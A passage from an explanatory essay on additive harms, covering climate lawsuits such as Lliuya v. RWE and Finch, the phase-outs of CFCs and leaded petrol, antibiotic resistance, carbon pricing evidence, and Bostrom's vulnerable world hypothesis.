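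A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 on the usual ground that, with so many emitters, the flood risk would have existed without RWE. The higher regional court in Hamm heard the appeal and ruled on 28 May 2025. Its judges relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners demand that others stop interfering with their property. They held that a large emitter can have a duty to prevent such harm and, if it refuses, can owe a part of the cost proportional to its share of emissions.

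The court rejected several objections from RWE. It held that government permits for the power stations did not require a stranger to tolerate damage from them, and that the distance to Peru made no difference. RWE also warned that everybody would be able to sue everybody else. The judges answered that only a significant contribution counts, and that 0.38% is significant for a single emitter.

The Hamm court's limit on liability is practical because it keeps households out of court, and suing a billion drivers would cost more than the drivers could pay. But small emissions also add to warming, so under the court's rule many small emitters could together cause more warming than RWE, and none of them would owe anything.

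RWE's intentions didn't matter, because an owner who relies on section 1004 does not have to prove fault. Foreseeability did matter, and the judges held that a company in RWE's position could have known from the mid-1960s that rising CO2 emissions would warm the planet. That is when the report to President Johnson appeared, about 25 years before the date most philosophers choose.

Lliuya still lost because the judges concluded that his property was not in serious danger. Court-appointed experts estimated about a 1% chance that a flood would reach his house in the next 30 years, and they expected any water to be a few centimetres deep and too slow to damage the walls. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether RWE's emissions had helped to melt the glacier.

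The failure shows a problem that has little to do with attribution science, which is that an additive harm can be spread thinly over its victims as well as its causes. The judges weighed the danger to one house, though other homes lie in the flood's path. A risk too small to entitle one owner to protection may be large for a whole city.

### Approving fuel that customers will burn

Accountants class the CO2 released when customers burn a mine's coal or a field's oil as "scope 3" emissions. Judges also rule on whether officials must count these emissions before approving a project. This question is narrower than liability because nobody has to pay, but judges still have to decide what the project causes.

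In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that the council had acted unlawfully by approving oil wells without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The council had accepted the developer's explanation, set out in Stephenson Harwood's *Scope 3 Emissions Reporting*, that burning the oil was not part of the project, was outside the developer's control and would be dealt with by other rules. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, noted that both sides agreed the oil would inevitably be burned. Extracting it was therefore both necessary and sufficient for those emissions, which he regarded as the strongest possible causal connection. He contrasted oil with steel, which can be made into so many things that nobody could predict the resulting emissions.

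Climate change would have happened without the Surrey wells, but the emissions from their oil would not have, so the "but for" test gives a different result here, where it is applied to those emissions.

The Australian case concerned the Mount Pleasant coal mine in New South Wales. A state planning commission let the owner, MACH Energy, keep mining until 2048 and double its output to as much as 21 million tonnes of coal a year. The extension would release about 870 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, 98% of them when customers burn the coal, according to *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026). That total is about 2% of what the world will emit in 2026.

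On 7 October 2026 the High Court of Australia ruled, by three judges to two, for the local residents who had challenged the approval. A planning rule required the commission to consider conditions that would minimise emissions "to the greatest extent practicable". For the emissions from burning the coal, the commission had considered only whether national policies and agreements such as the Paris Agreement would regulate them, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits. The majority held that this was not enough.

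The judges said less about causation than the headlines suggested. All five agreed that the commission had properly considered the mine's likely environmental impacts, and so rejected the lower court's reason for ruling against it. They therefore did not decide whether climate change counts as an impact in the mine's own locality. The law professor Hilson (2026), in *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation*, writes that much of the judgment depends on the wording of New South Wales rules, though he expects it to matter abroad. A lower court will now decide whether new conditions can save the approval. Parliament can also change the wording of the rules. The regional journalist Crosby (2026), in *The High Court coal win that may close the door it opened*, argues that a backlash before the next election could remove these emissions from planning decisions for good.

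Five weeks later, on 13 November, the Supreme Court of Norway ruled that the government had wrongly approved three oil and gas developments in the North Sea. The assessments had covered emissions from building and running the fields but not from burning the fuel. All eleven judges agreed that European Union rules, which Norway applies, required officials to assess emissions from burning the fuel as well and estimate their effect on global warming, according to the court's summary, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026).

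The judges split six to five. The majority held that before approving a field, officials must consider its emissions together with those of the other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian shelf. If ministers assessed each field alone, they could approve a hundred of them and correctly conclude each time that the effect on temperature was too small to measure.

The Norwegian and Australian rulings require officials to know and consider the size of a contribution, but leave them free to decide that the fuel is worth it. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields In Landmark Climate* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the Norwegian fields did not have to close and that two of the three were already producing. The energy minister, Terje Aasland, said that his ministry would follow the requirements in its new assessment, and he may well approve the fields again.

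### When somebody else would sell the fuel

Norway had also argued that if it produced less oil and gas, other producers would replace much of the lost supply. The Government of Norway (2025) told the court that advises Norwegian judges on European rules that the emissions from burning a field's oil are fairly easy to calculate, but the net effect on the world's emissions is much harder to estimate. It also argued that exporters should not have to account for fuel their customers burn.

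The first point is true, but it is a better reason to publish the easy figure than to publish neither. The Norwegian court of appeal reached much the same conclusion in November 2025, ruling that officials had to assess full (gross) emissions and could add a net estimate only as a supplement, according to the law firm Schjødt's *Norwegian court invalidates PDO approvals over climate assessment*.

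In *Finch*, Lord Leggatt cited a UN report which found that each barrel of oil left in the ground lowers world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. The top of that range matches the estimate for the Keystone XL pipeline. On these figures, replacement by other oil can considerably reduce a project's share of the harm, but at least a fifth remains.

Justice Shaun McElwaine, an Australian federal judge, was more accommodating. He upheld a regulator's decision to accept the energy company Woodside's claim that gas from its Scarborough field would displace dirtier fuels elsewhere, RenewEconomy reported. Woodside's plan also included a worst case in which all 778 million tonnes of the project's emissions were additional, and put them at 0.33% of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. Those emissions are 0.52% of the 150 billion tonnes now left. Because the budget is shrinking, the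 same project's contribution looks smaller the earlier it is assessed.

The replacement argument succeeded most clearly for Shell. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but held that an absolute limit on customers' emissions would be ineffective. About two thirds of the customers' emissions come from fuel that Shell buys from other producers and resells, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a legal website. If Shell stopped trading that fuel, another trader would sell it and people would burn the same amount.

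The court had a good point that a trader who stops selling oil leaves the supply unchanged, unlike a producer that leaves oil in the ground. The argument is much weaker for the remaining third, which Shell extracts or refines itself.

A Paris court took a different approach in June 2026, in a case against TotalEnergies under a French law that requires large companies to identify serious risks from their activities. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the court reasoned that extracting, refining and selling a barrel of oil "inevitably" leads to its combustion, and that the company can influence future emissions through its investments. The judges treated the company as having a duty because it contributed strongly enough to the emissions and had the power to change that contribution. They did not ask whether the emissions would have happened anyway.

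Across these cases, the size of the contribution explains very little about who won.

| Contribution | CO2 at stake | Warming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra Dutch cuts in *Urgenda* | about 11 million tonnes a year | 0.000005°C | Government had to make the cuts |
| Scarborough gas project | 778 million tonnes | 0.0004°C | Approval stood |
| Mount Pleasant mine extension | 870 million tonnes | 0.0004°C | Approval unlawful |
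| American transport in *Massachusetts v. EPA* | 1.7 billion tonnes a year | 0.0008°C | Agency had to reconsider |
| RWE since industrialisation | about 7 billion tonnes | 0.003°C | Company owed nothing |

In the table, the smallest contribution led to the strictest order and the largest led to no payment. The claimants' requests are a better guide to the outcomes than the size of the contribution. The Dutch foundation wanted a government to do its part from then on, while Lliuya wanted one company to pay one property owner. The Scarborough and Mount Pleasant projects are almost the same size, but different laws applied to them.

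### Deception and the American cases

None of the rulings so far depended on whether anyone had acted in good faith. But states, cities and counties in the United States have sued oil companies for the cost of climate damage, and their claims often center on deception.

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018. The two governments want compensation for the costs of wildfires, floods and heat, and allege that the companies knew what their products would do and misled the public. That allegation helps to answer the objection that the companies sold a lawful product that everybody, including Boulder's residents, wanted.

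But alleging deception makes causation harder to prove in one respect. A company's share of the harm from selling oil follows from the tonnes it sold, but its share of the harm from lying about oil is only the extra fuel that people burned because of the lies, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Consumer protection suits, such as the one by Massachusetts against ExxonMobil, avoid this problem because the state seeks penalties for misleading statements and doesn't have to trace climate damage to the company.

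Boulder's case has not reached these questions. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed it to go ahead in May 2025, reasoning that a claim for damages does not regulate emissions and that the federal Clean Air Act does not bar one. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard argument on 5 October 2026. They argue that CO2 from the whole world caused the damage, so only federal law can apply, and that a state that makes sellers pay for worldwide emissions is in effect regulating those emissions. The justices had also asked the parties whether the Court could hear the case at this early stage. If the companies win on the question of federal law, similar suits across the country will probably end before any jury weighs a company's share of the harm.

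The companies argue that because the harm adds up from many contributions, the more widely those contributions are spread, the weaker any one state's claim to judge them. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2021, when it upheld the dismissal of New York City's suit against five oil companies.

New York State then passed the Climate Change Superfund Act of 2024, which was meant to collect $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases since 2000. Each would pay in proportion to its emissions, so a company with 3% of the covered total would owe $2.25 billion. The state would not have to show that a company had lied or been careless, or that its emissions had caused any particular damage. The act dropped the "but for" test, as governments can when they write a tax. Other states and business groups challenged the act, arguing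 that one state cannot charge for emissions released all over the world, and a federal court ruled against it in 2026.

Legislators can also block such claims. In New Zealand, the Māori elder Mike Smith sued seven large companies, including the dairy exporter Fonterra, over their contribution to climate change. The Supreme Court let the case go to trial in 2024, noting that judges had long dealt with polluters who each fouled part of a river. The government has since decided to bar such claims by statute before the trial, according to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026).

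## The record of other technologies: which additive harms were stopped

Besides deciding who can sue, legislators can ban or restrict the product that does the harm. They did this with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that once cooled most of the world's refrigerators, and with the lead that refiners added to petrol. Antibiotics also do harm that builds up from many small uses, but nobody proposes to ban them. Like coal, all three products met a real need.

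### CFCs

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, looked for a safer gas and settled on a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that was neither flammable nor toxic. He demonstrated this to chemists in 1930 by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and solvents.

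CFCs are safe to breathe because they react with almost nothing, but for the same reason almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts for more than 100 years, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review by scientists from 30 countries. After finding CFCs in the air over the whole length of the Atlantic, the chemist James Lovelock and two colleagues wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

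A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases end up, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Ultraviolet light breaks the CFCs apart and frees their chlorine, which then reacts with ozone (O3) and with single oxygen atoms:

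Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again. One atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Molina and Rowland expected the concentration of CFCs to reach 10 to 30 times its 1974 level.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, while the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of the eventual ozone loss from 16.5% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, argued for waiting until the science was firmer.

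In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica* that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third in little more than a decade. No model had predicted this. Forecasters had expected a small loss spread over the planet, but the harm came first as a large loss in one place. The forecasts had left out the clouds that form in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere, whose particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* treats the ozone hole as a threshold that the world crossed in the early 1980s, though the measurements show a steep decline over several years, so the threshold was not a sharp one.

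Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and by 2010 for the rest. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones convert their factories. World consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001, according to the UN Environment Programme. In November 2026, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

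The United States had an unusually strong reason to sign the ozone treaty. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein cites government estimates from the time that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The benefits would be about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. In the example of the 1,000 people, holding back leaves each person 9.985 worse off whatever the others do. By these estimates, the United States would have gotten back about 65 times what it spent, even acting alone. The benefit estimates extend more than a century ahead, but acting alone would still have been worthwhile if they were ten times too high. Ozone negotiators therefore had a much easier problem to solve than climate negotiators do.

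### Recovery and loose ends

Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell quickly, but the amount already in the atmosphere is falling slowly. Over Antarctica it peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NOAA's 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full report of the next edition, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's web page.

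The size of the ozone hole also depends on the weather, so a single year does not show this progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because the winds that trap cold air around the South Pole were unusually strong, according to NOAA (2026). It averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

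An earlier paper, *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman and colleagues, 2009), modelled a world without the treaty. In the model, CFC production grew by 3% a year and two thirds of the planet's ozone was gone by 2065. CFCs also trap heat, and the 2022 assessment estimates that the treaty will avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century compared with similar uncontrolled growth. Much of that warming might not have happened even without the treaty, because firms would probably have cut back once the damage became obvious.

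Old building insulation and landfills still leak CFCs, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025). Illegal CFC-11 added to these leaks in the 2010s. Monitoring stations picked up more of the gas in the air than countries' reports could explain, and scientists traced at least half of the extra emissions to eastern China. Emissions then fell substantially. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that the illegal gas would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about two years if most of it had gone into foam, which releases it slowly.

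An exemption in the treaty may do more damage than the illegal production. It covers chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and negotiators allowed it because they expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. Instead, production for this purpose rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6% escapes, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years late.

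The substitutes for CFCs also caused additive harm. Industry replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with HFCs, which damage it very little but are often powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut HFCs too, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). But at their meeting in November 2026, governments were still trying to explain why the air holds more HFC-23, a by-product and potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for, and they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

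### Leaded petrol

Midgley had already solved another problem for General Motors. Petrol in the early 1920s tended to ignite too soon in the cylinder, which made engines knock and kept engineers from building more powerful and efficient ones. In 1921 he found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923 under the brand name Ethyl, which left out the word "lead". The company's researchers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, but engines needed far more of it, and nobody could patent it.

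Lead was a known poison. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive for petrol. Around the same time, doctors began to warn about the fuel itself. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, but it cautioned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and asked for further research at public expense.

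The industry paid for the research on lead. Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the company that made the lead additive Ethyl, dominated the field for four decades. He maintained that lead occurs naturally in the body and does harm only above a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. If he had been right, each driver's exhaust would have been harmless as long as people's total exposure kept their blood lead below that threshold.

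He was wrong about both the natural level and the threshold. *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, by the geochemist Clair Patterson (1965), argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as their ancestors. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (Needleman et al., 1979) measured lead in the milk teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren. The children with the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least. *Low-level environmental lead exposure and children's intellectual function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) later combined data on 1,333 children from several countries.

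| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | Loss of IQ points | Loss per microgram |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

The first micrograms of lead do the most harm. This is the opposite of Kehoe's theory and of the usual assumption about warming, that damage rises faster than temperature. So cutting lead by half in a heavily polluted city brings much less than half the benefit of removing it all, and the last cuts bring the most.

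American regulators first acted for a different reason. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so cars fitted with them, starting with the 1975 models, needed unleaded petrol. Average blood lead in the United States dropped by 37% between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol fell, according to *Chronological trend in blood lead levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest and colleagues, 1983). The Environmental Protection Agency then cut the lead permitted in petrol by about 90% at the start of 1986, after estimating that the benefits would be roughly ten times the cost. Young American children averaged 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s and average less than one today.

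Elsewhere the phase-out of leaded petrol took much longer. According to Smithsonian Magazine (2021), 117 countries still used it less than 20 years before service stations stopped selling it. Innospec, the last large maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. Service stations in Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, ran out in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

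The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.4 trillion a year, according to NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021). The money figure comes from a 2010 study at California State University, Northridge, and includes savings from lower crime, though researchers dispute the link between lead and crime. The fall in blood lead is far better evidence, because doctors measured it directly as leaded petrol use fell.

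Leaded petrol is a poor example of harm done innocently. The companies knew from the first year that their additive killed workers, and they had an alternative. But most drivers meant well, since they only wanted an engine that ran smoothly and could not learn of the danger from the name on the pump.

### Antibiotics

A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for pneumonia may save the patient's life. The drug also kills the susceptible bacteria in the patient's body and leaves any resistant ones room to multiply and spread to other people. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use would breed resistance.

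Researchers can detect the effect of a single course of antibiotics, which is impossible with a single tonne of CO2. Céire Costelloe and colleagues (2010) pooled earlier studies in *Effect of antibiotic prescribing in primary care on antimicrobial resistance in individual patients*. In the two months after treatment for a urinary infection, patients' odds of carrying resistant bacteria were 2.5 times those of untreated patients. Within a year the ratio had fallen to 1.3. The patient who benefits from the antibiotic therefore also bears part of the harm.

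Drug-resistant infections killed 1.14 million people in 2021 who would have survived if the drugs had worked, according to *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), by the GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators. They expect 1.91 million such deaths in 2050 and more than 39 million between 2025 and 2050. A larger figure often given with these, 8.22 million deaths in 2050, also includes people who die with a resistant infection but might have died even if it had been treatable. According to CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050*, better health care, infection prevention, new drugs and less inappropriate use of existing ones could reduce these deaths.

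The evidence is mixed on whether resistance fades when people use less of a drug. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and related drugs by about 40% in the early 1990s, and the share of resistant streptococci fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996, according to *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics on erythromycin resistance* (Seppälä and colleagues, 1997). British doctors almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides in the 1990s, but resistance in gut bacteria at a London hospital rose from 40% to 46%, according to *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne and colleagues, 2001). One likely reason is that the resistance genes are passed on together with genes for resistance to drugs still in use.

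No doctor can apply Kagan's calculation to antibiotics with much confidence. Most courses of treatment probably add very little harm, while one may produce a strain that spreads worldwide. Doses also can't be treated as equal units, because a dose in a crowded hospital and a dose on a remote farm do different amounts of harm. The easiest prescriptions to cut are those that help nobody. At least 30% of antibiotic prescriptions in American clinics were unnecessary in 2010–11, according to *Prevalence of Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions Among US Ambulatory Care Visits* (Fleming-Dutra and colleagues, 2016). A general cut could easily do more harm than good, because many people in poor countries die for lack of any antibiotic.

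### Comparing the four cases

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Antibiotics | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few dozen companies | A handful of additive makers | Many drug makers, millions of prescribers | Thousands of producers, billions of users |
| Substitute and its cost | Cheaper in spray cans, dearer in refrigerators | Better refining, usually 1–2 US cents a litre | None for many serious infections | Now cheap for much electricity, dear for steel and aviation |
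| Delay before harm showed | About 50 years | A year for workers, decades for children | A few years for most drugs | More than a century |
| How long the stock lasts | Decades to over a century | Weeks in air, decades in bone, longer in soil | Years, sometimes indefinitely | Centuries, and partly many thousands of years |
| Size of the benefit | Moderate | Small | Very large | Very large |
| Who is harmed | People everywhere, especially the fair-skinned | Children near traffic | Patients with resistant infections | Mostly people in hot, poor countries and people not yet born |

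Governments ended the two harms caused by technologies with few producers, affordable substitutes and smaller benefits. In both cases, much of the gain from acting went to the country that acted. For example, a country that removes lead from its petrol protects its own children. By contrast, a country that bears 1% of climate damage gains only about $2 from preventing a tonne of CO2 that does $230 of harm.

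Four cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, because CFCs and leaded petrol share nearly all of them. Separating the effect of having few producers from that of having a cheap substitute would take a technology with only one of those features. CFCs and leaded petrol are also famous partly because governments ended them, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed.

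Even four cases can refute a general rule. Leaded petrol had few producers and a known alternative from the start, but its phase-out ended 97 years after the first deaths at the factories, so those features do not guarantee a quick end. Regulation can also begin before a substitute is ready. In 1987 industry had no finished replacement for CFCs in many uses, and according to the 2022 assessment, the treaty stimulated the development of HCFCs and HFCs. The affordable substitute in the table is therefore partly a result of the ban.

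### What has lowered emissions

Fossil fuels are a better test of what substitutes and rules can do, because dozens of countries have tried different policies at different times. In the decade to 2025, 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil CO2 emissions while growing, compared with 22 in the decade before, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026). These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024.

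CSIRO projects that fossil emissions in 2026 will fall by 0.9% in China and 1.5% in the European Union, and rise by 1.3% in the United States and 4.4% in India. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about half a billion tonnes more CO2 than in 2025, which offsets two thirds of the growth from rising demand. On those figures, clean technology alone would not have stopped emissions from rising in 2026, and the oil shortage offset the remaining growth.

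Substitutes became cheap partly because governments paid for them while they were expensive. Roser reports that the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the world's installed capacity doubled. Germany, Japan and other countries subsidised early buyers. Those buyers' panels replaced little coal, but together they helped lower the price for everyone who bought later.

A carbon price makes each emitter pay for part of the harm. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 pricing schemes in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing*. At least 17 of the schemes lowered emissions, by 5–21% compared with what would have happened without them. When the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the range fell to 4–15%.

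| Study | What it evaluated | Estimated effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) | 21 pricing schemes | 4–15% lower, after correction |
| Jessica Green (2021), *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* | Earlier evaluations | 0–2% lower per year |
| Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020), *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* | EU permit market, 2008–2016 | 3.8% lower across the EU |
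| Julius Andersson (2019), *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* | Swedish tax on transport fuel | About 6% lower in transport |

Green presents the effect as small and Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues present it as substantial, but their numbers are closer than those descriptions suggest. A cut of 1% a year amounts to about 10% after a decade. The estimates come from comparing a country or a group of factories with others that faced no price, not from experiments, so their accuracy depends on how well the groups were matched.

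*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024) searched for sudden large falls in emissions in 41 countries and matched them to about 1,500 policies. It found 63 successes, with an average fall of 19%. Most involved a combination of policies, such as a subsidy with a tax or a standard. The method misses policies that work gradually, so it cannot show that the other 1,400 or so failed.

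Most carbon prices have been low. According to the World Bank, they covered about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, at an average of about $19 a tonne. That average is about a twelfth of the central estimate of the damage a tonne does.

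## Theory: judging a technology before its harms have added up

Governments began to put a price on CO2 decades after scientists first warned about it, when a large amount had already built up in the atmosphere. To act sooner, they would have had to judge fossil fuels while there was almost no damage to point to.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

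His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for the present world order. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many follow their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

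Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

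Some of the technologies Bostrom calls "black balls" cause devastation only if someone intends harm. If anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, one person in a million willing to use it would be enough to ruin hundreds of cities. Additive harm can occur without anyone intending it, as in a type-2b vulnerability, where a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect is devastating. If only one person in a million drove, the planet would not warm noticeably, so the harm arises only when driving appeals to ordinary people for reasons such as money and convenience.

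### Worse global warming

Bostrom's example of a type-2b vulnerability is a fictional version of climate change. In it, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the world warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. Fossil fuels are more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy is more expensive. The gases might build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rose sharply. He adds that we may also have to assume that geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, is impossible.

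He admits that such a sensitive climate is far-fetched. The air held about 4,000 parts per million of CO2 in the Cambrian period, roughly ten times as much as now, and complex life would probably not have evolved if the climate had been that sensitive. He finds it easier to imagine that CFCs, which are also strong greenhouse gases, had been useful on a far larger scale and had warmed the planet after a long delay.

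Bostrom never explains why real warming falls short of his bar, but the likely reason is that the expected harm is too small. He took 3–4.5°C by 2100 as a typical forecast without serious action, and expected the effects to be harmful overall. Bressler's central estimate, for 4.1°C of warming, is about 83 million deaths from heat and cold by 2100. That is an enormous harm, but about a fifteenth of the 1.2 billion deaths that would meet Bostrom's bar.

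Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, takes this to imply that actual warming is not a significant threat, and objects that a central estimate should not be what is compared with a threshold. Suppose that warming is expected to cost 10% of world output and that the possible losses follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the chance of losing more than half of output is about one in 30,000. If it is 20 points, the chance is about one in 44. The average loss is the same in both cases, but greater uncertainty makes catastrophe far more likely.

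Baum and Bostrom can both be right, because a type-2b vulnerability makes devastation extremely likely, and a chance of one in 44 is well below that, though still far too high to ignore. But Baum's argument applies to anything people understand poorly. He accepts that it puts the burden of proof on those who say a risk is not catastrophic, which is a heavy burden to place on every new technology.

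### When everybody would have agreed to go ahead

Type-2b disasters happen because people cannot agree to stop. In a type-0 vulnerability, the main actors would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms.

Bostrom shows how competent people can make such mistakes with the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Nine years earlier, other calculations had correctly shown that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, but a similar error in those calculations could have killed everyone.

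Early fossil fuel use resembles type-0, though the harm was slower and falls short of devastation. A world government with the best scientific advice of 1908 would have approved of coal, since Arrhenius was telling readers to expect a better climate and bigger harvests. By 1990 governments knew of the danger, but each had reasons to let the others cut emissions first, which is the type-2b pattern. The fuel was the same in both periods, so the type depends on what people know as well as on the technology.

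The harm built up slowly, which left time to correct the mistake. About 92% of industrial CO2 was emitted after 1938, so most of the damage came from continuing to burn fossil fuels after people could have learned that it was harmful.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more closely, and governing the whole world effectively.

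Giving up technological progress altogether would mean stopping inventive work nearly everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up a single technology can also do great harm. Nobody had a cheap general replacement for fossil fuels before the late twentieth century, and fertiliser made largely from natural gas and coal feeds about half the world. Bostrom prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The German and Japanese subsidies for solar panels are a good example.

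Inventors often say that if they do not develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that anybody whose work makes no difference to when an invention arrives is wasting time and money. If the work does make the invention arrive sooner, holding back delays the danger, and even a month's delay can matter.

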